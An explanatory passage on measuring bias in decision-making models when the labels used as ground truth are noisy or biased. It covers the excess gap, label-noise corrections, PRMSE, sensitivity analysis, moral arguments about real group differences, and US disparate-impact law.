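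Equal selection rates can still be checked correctly because the criterion doesn't use the labels. Equal true positive rates can still be checked under the first error, which labels some qualified people "unqualified" at random. The people still labelled "qualified" are a random sample of those who qualify, so the share of them whom the firm accepts is correct. But the people labelled "unqualified" now include some who qualify, so the labels no longer identify unqualified people correctly. The excess gap is wrong under either error because both change one group's share of "yes" labels.

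A fairness criterion that survives label errors in this sense can still lead to bad decisions. When the labels underrate the disadvantaged group, the firm raises its cutoffs for both groups and accepts fewer people than it should. The result can be much worse without any fairness criterion. In a simulation with US credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh found that even fairly low rates of label error led the firm to reject every Black applicant.

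The excess gap does better when wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which all of group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier designed to have equal true positive rates appears to achieve 50% in both groups, but the true rates are 50% in group A and 67% in group B. Of the 600 people in group B, 75 are wrongly labelled "yes" and 75 are wrongly labelled "no", so the labels still give the correct total for the group, and the excess gap is correct too. Half of each group qualifies, and the classifier selects 50% of group A and 33% of group B, so the excess gap is about 17 points whether it is calculated from the given labels or the true ones.

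An evaluator who suspects that the labels contain careless errors, but about as many in one direction as the other, can therefore trust the excess gap more than error rates. If the errors mostly run in one direction, as with undetected crime or overlooked talent, the excess gap is a poor choice of measure.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing for the decision. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs, who could then receive extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims and are generally higher for sicker patients.

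The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They found little sign of bias when they compared the program's scores with actual costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The comparison with health gave a very different result. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme of extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust. Because costs understate how ill Black patients are, a model that predicts costs accurately will rank them too low for extra care.

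To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation still ranks patients within each race by their cost-based scores and changes only the number of places for each race, so 46.5% is not the share of Black patients among the sickest 3%.

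In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The selection rates here are calculated from the published shares, with Black patients making up 11.9% of the sample.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
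| Total costs | 14.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 2.6 points |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 4.2 points |

These are all prediction-based gaps. The main results don't include selection by actual costs or conditions, so the excess gaps can't be calculated. But an audit that used costs as its benchmark could not have detected the problem, because costs already understated Black patients' needs.

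Doctors' decisions would have been only a slightly better label. Doctors could enrol patients after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

Massive Science reports that Optum, the company behind the program, objected that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a tool for predicting costs, based on one health system's incorrect use of it. If the program is meant to predict future spending, costs are the right label and the objection is sound. But the hospital used the scores to decide who needed extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that predicting costs was standard practice in the industry, so the problem was not one hospital's misuse. Whether a label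 is wrong depends on the decision it is used for, so the same program could pass an audit for budgeting and fail one for allocating care.

### How biased labels pass into models

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that label errors in the test data make a fairness audit unreliable, and that errors in the training data can teach a model to associate wrong labels with a group. The excess gap is most misleading when the same error occurs in both, because the model then reproduces the wrong labels that the evaluator treats as true.

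Prejudiced decision makers don't always produce a prejudiced model. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, consider police officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than White ones. The effect on a model depends on what its developers train it to predict:

- If it predicts whether officers searched someone, it inherits their bias.
- If it predicts whether officers found contraband, and the developers count everyone whom officers did not search as innocent, it also inherits the bias.
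- If it predicts whether officers found contraband, using only people whom they searched, more biased officers lead to lower predicted risks for Black people.

The reversal in the last case occurs because biased officers search many Black people who give little cause for suspicion, so searches of Black people succeed less often. The reversal requires that officers act partly on information missing from the data, and that the model's inputs include race or reveal it. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is accurate whenever it is recorded, which rules out officers who plant or ignore evidence. Their simulations with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013 gave the results they expected.

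Many hiring datasets, including the one Anzenberg and colleagues used, resemble the first case because their labels record employers' decisions. A model that learned the employers' prejudices from such labels could have an excess gap near zero.

How much of a bias a model learns depends on how well its features reveal group membership. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula for this. Suppose that the labels overrate men relative to women by an average of D points. Assume that within each sex this error is unrelated to the applicants' features, and that the model makes the best possible predictions of the labels. The model then adds D times the probability that the applicant is a man, as judged from the features, to the prediction it would make from correct labels, apart from a constant. Changing an application so that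 it seems to come from a man instead of a woman therefore has this effect:

change in score = change with correct labels + D × change in the probability of being a man

The researchers tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's. A model learned to predict these labels from text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Switching names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. By the formula, a bias of 2 points in the labels would add about 1.8 points to the effect of switching the cues. As the researchers increased the bias, a rule that accepted the top 20% of applicants admitted fewer women, and almost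 none when the labels overrated men by 5 points.

The same reasoning shows what a comparison with the labels would miss. Let a be the average estimated probability of being a man among men, minus the average among women. The error widens the gap in average labels by D but the gap in average predictions by only a × D, so it lowers the measured bias by (1 − a)D and raises the true bias by aD. If the features reveal sex completely, a is 1, and the model's predictions reproduce the whole error while the measured bias doesn't change. With a = 0.91 and D = 2, the measured bias would fall by about 0.2 points, so the model would look slightly better for women than the labels, although it had learned about 1.8 points of unearned advantage for men. These results concern average scores, but selection rates usually move in the same direction.

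The interview software could have learned the raters' bias in this way, because vocal pitch and other features reveal gender. In other datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias caused the most unfairness where the features strongly indicated group membership. Even when label bias was fairly weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data could be better than including it with biased labels.

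High accuracy does not protect against wrong labels, because developers usually measure accuracy against those same labels. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when labels are biased, adding features can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome, even though the features should improve its predictions of the labels. This happened in the admissions experiment, where models that used the full text embeddings predicted the altered scores better, but the original scores worse, than a model restricted to criteria that admissions officers consider important.

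A biased model also doesn't prove that its labels were biased. With the unaltered admissions scores, the text-based model favoured applications with female cues by about 0.6 points, though this estimate is uncertain. Yet Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores after accounting for the officers' criteria. They suspect that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. The same could be true of a hiring program at Amazon that penalised résumés containing the word "women's". A model that lacked information about relevant qualifications could have learned a similar penalty from accurate labels, although most commentators blame prejudice in the company's past hiring decisions.

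## What can an evaluator do when the labels are doubtful?

An evaluator who doubts the labels can improve them, correct for their errors, or work out how large the errors would have to be to change the result. Each option needs different evidence, and most handle random error better than a prejudice that all the raters share.

| Remedy | Evidence needed | Random error | Bias shared by all raters |
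|---|---|---|---|
| Better rating procedures | Control over how people rate | Reduces it | May reduce it, but can't confirm this |
| Reliability correction, true-score methods | Several ratings of the same people | Corrects it | Misses it |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range of error rates | Covers it | Covers it if the range is wide enough |
| Second label | Another measure of the same people | Reveals some of it | Reveals it if the second label is free of it |
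| Small set of better labels | Accurate labels for a random sample | Corrects it | Corrects it if the better labels are free of it |
| Models of the raters' decisions | Past decisions, plus accurate labels for some other people | Mostly misses it | Estimates it roughly |

### Improving the ratings

Besides diverse panels and agreement checks, Booth and colleagues recommend frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard, and removing raters whose scores are outliers or of low quality.

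Adding raters reduces random error at a predictable rate. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). In the interview study, the averaged ratings had a reported reliability of 0.67. With three raters per student, that implies 0.40 for a single rater, so six raters would reach 0.80 and ten 0.87.

Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a study of how to compare automatic and human evaluation, points out that measures of agreement are not designed to detect such a bias. A shared bias can also raise agreement. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average, the variance between people is 1, and the averaged ratings contain random error with a variance of 0.5. The reliability is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If every rater marks group 2 down by one standard deviation, the variance between people rises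 to 1.25 and the reliability to 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71.

For the same reason, removing outlying raters can make the labels more biased. If most of a panel shares a prejudice, the outlier may be a rater who doesn't share it. A diverse panel helps only to the extent that its members' biases differ and partly cancel out.

An evaluator can also look for items that work differently across groups, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Suppose raters score each applicant on ten items, one of which is "seems confident". If women score lower on this item than men with the same total, the item may be measuring something other than hireability, and the evaluator can revise or drop it. But the total comes from the same raters, so if they mark women down equally on all ten items, the totals fall too and no item stands out. Booth and colleagues summarise the test as checking whether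 each item has the same correlation with the total in every group. That version is weaker still, because the correlations don't change if raters take the same amount off every woman's score on one item.

Finding a shared bias requires some knowledge of the right answer that doesn't come from the raters. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses recordings in which men and women speak the same sentences with prescribed emotions at prescribed intensities. Human raters judged the women's emotions to be more intense, even after the analysis controlled for these conditions. The women may have expressed the emotions more strongly, in which case the raters were right. If the raters were biased, the bias of the language models in the study could add to theirs, because the models erred in the same direction relative to the human ratings. An employer could run a similar test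 by having men and women record the same scripted interview answers and mixing these recordings with real interviews.

### Correcting for random error

Random error in the ratings shrinks Cohen's d, but the evaluator can correct for this by dividing the labels' d by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For hireability in the interview study, the correction changes d only from −0.11 to about −0.13, still far from the −0.37 in the predictions. The table applies the correction to every trait except agreeableness, which the software could not predict. The last column shows how low the reliability would have to be for random error to explain the whole discrepancy. This value is the squared ratio of the labels' d to the predictions' d.

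| Trait | d, labels | d, corrected | d, predictions | Reliability needed to explain the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.34 | −0.42 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Perceived intelligence | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.04 |
| Hireability | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.37 | 0.09 |

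Booth and colleagues report a single reliability rather than one for each trait, so the corrected values are approximate. But the hireability ratings would have to be over 90% noise to account for the discrepancy. The correction also has little effect on decisions. If scores are normally distributed, changing d from −0.11 to −0.13 shifts the expected split of the 51 places by about half a place.

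The correction always enlarges the difference, including any part that comes from prejudice, so it would make biased labels look like evidence of a larger real difference. It also assumes that the ratings are equally reliable for both groups. If they are not, the evaluator can multiply the variance of each group's labels by that group's reliability. In the earlier example, the labels have a variance of 1 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2, and the reliabilities are 1 and 0.67. Both corrected variances are 1, and the false gap of 4.5 points under a top-10% rule disappears. Correcting each group separately requires several ratings per person in each group, which the interview study had.

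### Comparing machine scores with true scores

Researchers who study automated essay scoring use the same idea to measure accuracy. They define an essay's true score as the average it would receive from an unlimited number of raters. Nobody can observe that average for a single essay, but two ratings of the same essays are enough to estimate how far a machine's scores are from the true scores overall.

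Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, explain the method. PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between machine scores and true scores) / (variance of true scores)

The evaluator gets both parts of the fraction by subtracting the raters' error variance, which is half the mean squared difference between two independent ratings of the same response. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.00, of which 0.35 is rater error, and the machine's mean squared error against the human scores is 0.50. The machine's error against the true scores is then 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, and the variance of the true scores is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.65, or 0.77. Without the correction, the same calculation gives 0.50.

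Loukina and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated responses, for which they knew the true scores. They evaluated one scoring system, which explained 80% of the variance in true scores, against pairs of simulated raters whose agreement ranged from low to high. Without the correction, the system seemed to explain from 43% to 71% of the variance, depending on the raters. With the correction, the estimate (PRMSE) stayed between 76% and 82%.

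They recommend a second rating for at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or about 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With too few second ratings, the PRMSE estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for the true value. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE for generative AI and notes that one human score per response isn't enough. According to Casabianca et al. in *PRMSE for Automated Scores*, no threshold for an adequate PRMSE is widely accepted.

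PRMSE measures accuracy but doesn't show which group a model favours. To check that, an evaluator can compare the groups' average scores in points instead of standard deviations. Random rater error cancels out in large groups, so the difference in average human scores estimates the difference in average true scores without correction. Selection rates need the correction because they depend on the spread of scores. In the earlier example, where the label-based gap was 4.3 points and the reliability was 0.67, the correction recovers the true gap of 5.2 points.

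Despite its name, a "true score" can be biased. Loukina and colleagues assume that the raters' errors are random and average zero. If every rater undervalues the writing of one group, averaging the scores of an unlimited number of such raters does not remove the prejudice, and it becomes part of the true score.

### Sensitivity analysis

Repeated ratings can't show how many crimes go undetected or how much talent every rater overlooks. An evaluator can still assume a range of label error rates and report the resulting range of excess gaps.

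For yes/no labels, the earlier formula gives the share of a group labelled "yes" (t) from the share that truly qualifies (c), the false "no" rate (m) and the false "yes" rate (f). Solving it for c gives

c = (t − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose the labels mark 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 as qualified, while the model selects 22% and 8%, so the measured excess gap is 4 points. There is no quota, so the correct decision is to select everyone who qualifies. The evaluator believes the labels never mark an unqualified person as qualified, but miss up to 10% of the qualified people in group 1 and up to 30% in group 2. The last two rows show the extremes.

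| Qualified people whom the labels miss | Truly qualified, group 1 | Truly qualified, group 2 | True gap | True excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10 points | +4.0 points |
| 10% in group 1, none in group 2 | 22.2% | 10% | 12.2 points | +1.8 points |
| None in group 1, 30% in group 2 | 20% | 14.3% | 5.7 points | +8.3 points |

The true excess gap is between 1.8 and 8.3 points, so the model widens the gap throughout this range. The evaluator can also report what label errors would overturn this result. The excess gap would be zero if the labels missed one in six qualified people in group 1 and none in group 2.

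If the labels also wrongly marked up to 2% of the unqualified people in either group as qualified, the range would widen to between −0.1 and 9.9 points, and the evaluator could no longer be sure of the direction.

Fogliato and colleagues developed this kind of analysis for programs that predict reoffending. They vary the assumed share of White defendants who reoffended without being arrested, without assuming which defendants these were. For each share, they find the ways of distributing the undetected reoffenders across the program's scores that would change a fairness measure the most.

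A standard test found that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that defendants with the same score had the same rearrest rate across races, but a small amount of undetected reoffending could change that result. If 4% of White defendants were undetected reoffenders, the program might fail the test, depending on their scores. At 7%, it might fail whatever their scores were. In a different test of calibration, 20 undetected reoffenders were enough to make the program fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, it took 30.

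Fogliato and colleagues also built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk of reoffending. This apparent bias could disappear if about 7% of the White offenders who reoffended had avoided arrest. Correcting the score to match the arrest data might then create a bias.

When labels are doubtful, the true value of some measures can fall anywhere in a very wide range. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for White defendants. If 12% of them were undetected reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. The excess gap avoids this problem because it depends only on how many reoffenders went undetected. If undetected reoffenders made up between 0%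 and 12% of White defendants, the true excess gap for COMPAS would be roughly 0 to 12 points.

Such a range is only as reliable as the assumptions that set its limits. Fogliato and colleagues suggest narrowing those assumptions with surveys in which people report their own offences and with research on wrongful arrests and convictions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a more general sensitivity analysis, based on causal models, that covers labels that stand in for the real outcome. It does not cover errors in people's recorded group, which would matter where evaluators have to estimate race, as in the tax audit research.

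### Repeating the test with a second label

If the same people have a second label, the evaluator can use it to calculate the excess gap again. Let t be the gap under the original label, u the gap under the second one and p the prediction-based gap. The two excess gaps are p − t and p − u, which differ by t − u. Because p cancels out, this difference measures how much the gap between the groups changes with the label, and it is the same for every model the evaluator tests.

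In the tax audit research, switching the label between total underreporting and credit overclaims would change any model's excess gap by 1.97 points. If the labels differ this much, someone has to choose which one fits the purpose of the decision.

When two labels give similar results, the conclusion doesn't depend on errors that affect only one of them, but the labels may still share errors. For example, a supervisor's later assessment of the people hired would be a weak check on interview ratings if supervisors and raters had the same prejudices, and rejected applicants would have no such assessment. Tay and colleagues note that ground truth for personality usually comes from self-reports or observers. These two sources are likely to have different flaws, so comparing them is more useful than comparing two panels of similar observers.

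*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a way to combine several imperfect measurements when no accurate labels exist.

### A small set of better labels

A second label for everyone may be too expensive, but an expert panel might be able to assess a few hundred people carefully. The evaluator can use these assessments to correct the original labels for the whole group:

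corrected rate = share labelled "yes" in the whole group + average of (better label − original label) in the sample

In the earlier example, 20% of each group qualifies, but the labels mark only 12% of group 2 as qualified. A model that repeats the labels has a measured excess gap of zero. Suppose experts assess 500 randomly chosen people in each group. They change no labels in group 1, but in group 2 they change about 40 from "unqualified" to "qualified", or 8% of the sample. The corrected rate is 20% in both groups, while the model still approves 20% of group 1 and 12% of group 2, so its excess gap is 8 points.

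The evaluator could also ignore the original labels and use only the experts' assessments. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* points out that this gives valid results but wastes information. In the example, group 2's rate would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If group 2 is much larger than the sample, combining the two sets of labels lowers the standard error to about 1.2, because the experts only have to establish how often the original labels are wrong.

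The sample must be random, or the evaluator must know each person's chance of being in it and weight the results by that chance. If experts review only complaints or borderline cases, the errors they find won't be representative. Small groups may need a higher sampling rate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) notes that when research combines a few human ratings with many from a language model, uniform sampling leaves too few ratings from rare groups. Those are groups of raters, but the same problem arises with groups of applicants.

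If the sampling is sound, bad original labels make the estimate of a total less precise but do not bias it. *“You” Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves this for online comments labelled by language models. Even if someone who knew the better labels had chosen the model's labels to mislead the researchers, the estimate would still be right on average, though the researchers would need to buy more of the better labels to make it as precise. Ratios of such estimates have a small bias, so the guarantee is stronger for the excess gap than for the adverse impact ratio.

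The method does not correct the better labels. In the same study, the estimate of how contagious toxic comments are depends on how the researchers obtain these labels. It approaches a risk ratio of 1.63 if they collect one rater's judgement per comment, and 2.39 if they collect every rater's. Both are valid estimates, but of different things. An evaluator therefore has to justify the choice of experts separately, since a panel that shares the raters' prejudices would confirm the original labels.

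The correction can also be imprecise if experts assess too few cases. If they change 5% of the labels in each group, the correction to the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 assessments per group, and about 2 with 1,000. Random tax audits are valuable for research partly because there are tens of thousands of them.

Better labels also help an evaluator judge attempts to repair a model. Isley and colleagues propose training models on scores for the criteria in a rubric instead of the full text of an application. Such scores can reveal less about the applicant's sex, so the model learns less of any bias in the labels. Suppose the labels overrate men by 2 points, and the full-text model learns 1.8 points of this while the rubric model learns only 0.4. Compared with the biased labels, the rubric model appears to favour women by 1.6 points and the full-text model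 by only 0.2, so an evaluator without better labels would choose the full-text model, which favours men more.

### Estimating the raters' own bias

Sometimes the accurate labels cover different people from the ones the raters judged. A hospital may have an expert panel's diagnoses for one set of patients and its doctors' decisions for another. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to link the two:

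1. For each decision maker, train a model to predict that person's past decisions.
2. Adjust the model's cutoffs so that, in both groups, it selects the same multiple of the number of people the decision maker selected.
3. Apply the model to the people with accurate labels, to estimate whom the decision maker would have selected.
4. Calculate the difference between the groups' true positive rates and divide it by the multiple from step 2.

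The method uses the tendency of models to reproduce the bias in their training data. The second step is meant to remove bias that the training itself adds.

Dong and colleagues prove that this gives the correct answer if the models have the right mathematical form and both sets of people come from the same population. The proof relies on a demanding consequence of the first condition, which is that once we know the decision maker's choice, the model's prediction must give no further information about who is truly qualified. Careless mistakes would often violate this. If a tired recruiter rejects one excellent applicant, a model of that recruiter will probably still select similar applicants, so the mistake won't show up in the estimate. The method is better suited to consistent prejudice, which is hardest to detect with the other remedies.

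The researchers tested it on four public datasets, covering income, credit default, promotion and hospital readmission. They simulated the accurate labels and the decisions. The simulated decision makers selected about 95% of the qualified men but 50% to 90% of the qualified women. The researchers deliberately gave the models the wrong mathematical form. The table shows the average error in the estimated difference between true positive rates, as a range across datasets and settings.

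| Method | 100 accurate labels per group | 400 accurate labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Models of each person's decisions | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| A model trained only on the accurate labels | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Difference in selection rates | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Confident learning | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.25 |

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding wrong labels. It assumes that errors are random among people with the same true label, so it isn't designed for errors that depend on the group. In half of the tests, the true biases averaged about 0.23, so an evaluator who declared everyone unbiased would have done about as well as one who used confident learning.

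With 400 accurate labels per group, the method could detect a decision maker who overlooks 30% more of the qualified women than of the qualified men. It is less useful for correcting an excess gap of a few points. If 20% of each group qualifies, an error of 0.05 in the difference between true positive rates changes the labels' excess gap by only 1 point. But the evaluator also needs the difference between false positive rates, and the same error in that difference would change the gap by 4 points because it applies to the other 80%. Dong and colleagues say the method extends to other error rates, but they tested it only on true positive rates with simulated decision makers.

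## Does a gap in the true labels justify the same gap in decisions?

Suppose that accurate labels select 20% of one group and 10% of another. Software that selects the same shares has an excess gap of zero, so the method detects no bias. The same would be true if the labels and the software both selected 40% and 1%, because the method measures only departures from the label-based gap. Whether an employer, hospital or tax authority should reproduce that gap in its decisions is a moral and legal question, and people can disagree about it even if they agree on all the numbers.

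### The case for reproducing a real difference

Ignoring real differences can harm the group that is worse off. In the simulated aid programme for Peru, selecting rural and urban regions at equal rates would cut the rural share of aid from 97% to 39%, even though rural regions are much poorer and the programme is meant to favour poorer regions.

Equal acceptance rates can also harm individuals. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 100 of the 1,000 in group 2 qualify for 300 places. Taking 150 from each group means rejecting 50 qualified people from group 1 and accepting 50 unqualified people from group 2. The 50 rejected people may have had no part in causing the gap.

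### The case against

A real difference between groups can result from an earlier injustice. If one group went to worse schools, accurate labels will show lower skills for that group, and an employer who follows them will carry the disadvantage over into wages. Jobs also teach skills, so current decisions help produce the gap in later labels.

This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Past injustice tends to make people poorer and sicker, so a programme that accurately measures need will direct more help to them. But past injustice also tends to lower their test scores and raise their recorded risk, so they are turned down for more jobs and loans.

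What the true label measures may also be a poor basis for the decision. In the tax audit research, switching the true label from total underreporting to overclaimed credits reversed the gap between Black and non-Black claimants. Both labels came from the same random audits, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. The gap in overclaimed credits can justify the same gap in audits only if there is a good reason to pursue overclaimed credits.

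The interview study by Booth and colleagues has the same problem. Its raters judged students applying for an invented job, so nobody knows whether the students they preferred would have done the job better.

### Trusting the data or assuming equality

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, trace many disputes of this kind to unstated assumptions. They distinguish the construct, the observed data and the decision, and describe two opposing beliefs about how the data relate to the construct:

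- **"What you see is what you get."** The data represent the construct with little distortion, so a difference between groups in the data is a real difference.
- **"We're all equal."** The groups are essentially the same at the level of the construct, so a difference in the data comes from how society produced or recorded it.

Someone who trusts the data can treat people fairly by giving similar decisions to people with similar data. Someone who assumes the groups are equal will see that policy as discrimination and want to correct for group differences in the data, but to the first person, this correction treats similar people differently. No procedure can satisfy both, because they disagree about who is similar to whom.

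The disagreement over the excess gap is about how much of the label-based gap to subtract. A person who fully trusts the labels subtracts all of it, and a person who assumes the groups are equal subtracts none. Yeom and Tschantz argue that an intermediate view is more realistic. The table shows how far four models would depart from the real gap if the label-based gap were 10 points and all, half or none of it were real.

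| Prediction-based gap | All of the label-based gap is real | Half is real | None is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | +4 | +9 | +14 |
| 10 points | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 6 points | −4 | +1 | +6 |
| 0 points | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The model that widens the gap to 14 points favours group 1 too much on any of these views, so people can object to it without agreeing about the labels. Their disagreement matters for models that preserve or narrow the gap. The table doesn't cover the case where the labels understate the real gap, as medical costs understated how ill Black patients were.

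*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter for Stanford's MSE 125 course, gives figures for COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The figures cover 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, police rearrested 52.3% of the Black defendants and 39.1% of the White defendants. COMPAS rated 57.6% of the Black defendants and 33.1% of the White defendants as medium or high risk. The label-based gap is therefore 13.2 points and the prediction-based gap is 24.5 points, which leaves an excess gap of 11.3 points.

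The cutoff doesn't explain the increase, since the program flagged about as many people overall (48%) as police rearrested (47%). These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-zero bias amplification that Wang and Russakovsky reported for COMPAS, so neither result should be generalized to the program as a whole.

Someone who trusts rearrest records can still object to the added 11.3 points. Removing the other 13.2 points would mean deliberately giving Black defendants lower scores than the records support. The Stanford MSE 125 chapter treats this as a question of values, asking whether the difference in rearrests is itself an injustice and whether a risk score is the right place to correct it. The correction would also release more people who go on to be rearrested, and the victims of any new crimes would bear much of the harm.

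### The best reply on each side

Those who trust the labels can reply that, for many constructs, it is implausible to assume that groups are equal. Household surveys show that villages are poorer than cities, and older people are sicker than younger ones. If researchers may assume equality wherever they can't observe the construct, no evidence could count against the assumption.

Supporters of equality can answer that trusting the labels is just as hard to test, because two panels of raters who share a prejudice will confirm each other's scores. Friedler and colleagues also describe a version of the equality assumption that makes no factual claim. In that version, the groups may differ today, but the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the local school, and a fair decision should not depend on them.

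No evidence about the labels can refute the moral version, but that version needs a limit. A hospital can't hire a surgeon based on the skills the applicant would have had with a better education. The case for setting aside a real gap is strongest when the position develops the ability, as a college place or an apprenticeship does, and when a mistaken choice would do little harm to others. It is weakest when the person selected must perform well immediately and other people's safety depends on it.

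### Who is responsible for the gap?

One organisation often builds the predictions while another decides how to use them. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. They illustrate this with a bank. If p is the probability that a customer repays, the bank maximises its expected profit by lending when

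p > (loss from a default + profit from investing the money elsewhere) / (profit from a repaid loan + loss from a default).

The interest rate affects the cutoff, and therefore the gap between groups. Suppose a bank earns $10 on a repaid loan, loses $90 on a default and has no other use for the money. It should lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 90%. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to $20, the cutoff falls to about 82%.

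Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 300 of the 1,000 in group 2 have a 95% chance of repaying, and everyone else has an 85% chance. If these probabilities are accurate and don't change with the interest rate, 91% of group 1 and 88% of group 2 would repay.

| Profit from a repaid loan | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Prediction-based gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
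| $10 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | +27 points |
| $20 | 100% | 100% | 0 | −3 points |

The model is the same in both rows, but the bank's pricing moved the excess gap by 30 points, so it would be wrong to report either figure as a property of the model. The developers still share responsibility for the 27 points, because a model that better predicted who would repay would have left fewer people close to the cutoff.

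Scantamburlo and colleagues say the decision-maker should choose the fairness standard, which means deciding which groups to compare and how much profit or accuracy to give up. Developers often lack the context and the authority to make these choices. They are responsible for delivering a sound prediction and all the information the decision-maker needs to judge its effects. For the excess gap, that would include what the label measures, how it was distributed in each group, and the selection rates at a range of cutoffs.

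This division of responsibility helps with the dispute over the hospital program that predicted medical costs. The hospital was responsible for treating predicted cost as a measure of need. The company was responsible for making clear what the score measured and how it related to illness in each racial group. The division works less well when a company sells a finished product for a particular use, such as ranking applicants by hireability, because the developers have already chosen what the product is meant to measure and the customer may be unable to check the labels.

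An employer in the United States can't escape liability just by blaming its supplier. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, advised in *Title VII and AI* (2023) that employers could in many cases be responsible for tools designed by an outside vendor. The agency took this guidance off its website in January 2025, but the statute it interpreted remains in force.

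### What US employment law compares

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), compares only the groups' selection rates, so its result doesn't depend on what decisions based on the true labels would have been.

The rule and the excess gap can therefore disagree. Software can fail the rule without adding to a gap, as with perceived intelligence in the interview study, or pass the rule while changing the gap. Suppose decisions based on the true labels would select 10% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, but the software selects 12.5% of each. The software passes with a ratio of 1, although it removes group 2's advantage of 5 percentage points.

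Failing the rule does not make a practice illegal. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a case about unequal effects, known as disparate impact, has three steps once it reaches summary judgment or trial:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
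3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Labels become relevant at the second step if they measure job performance. An employer can defend a test under the Guidelines by showing that its scores predict important elements of work behaviour. This requires the predictions to correlate with the labels, but that correlation can be high even when the test widens a gap.

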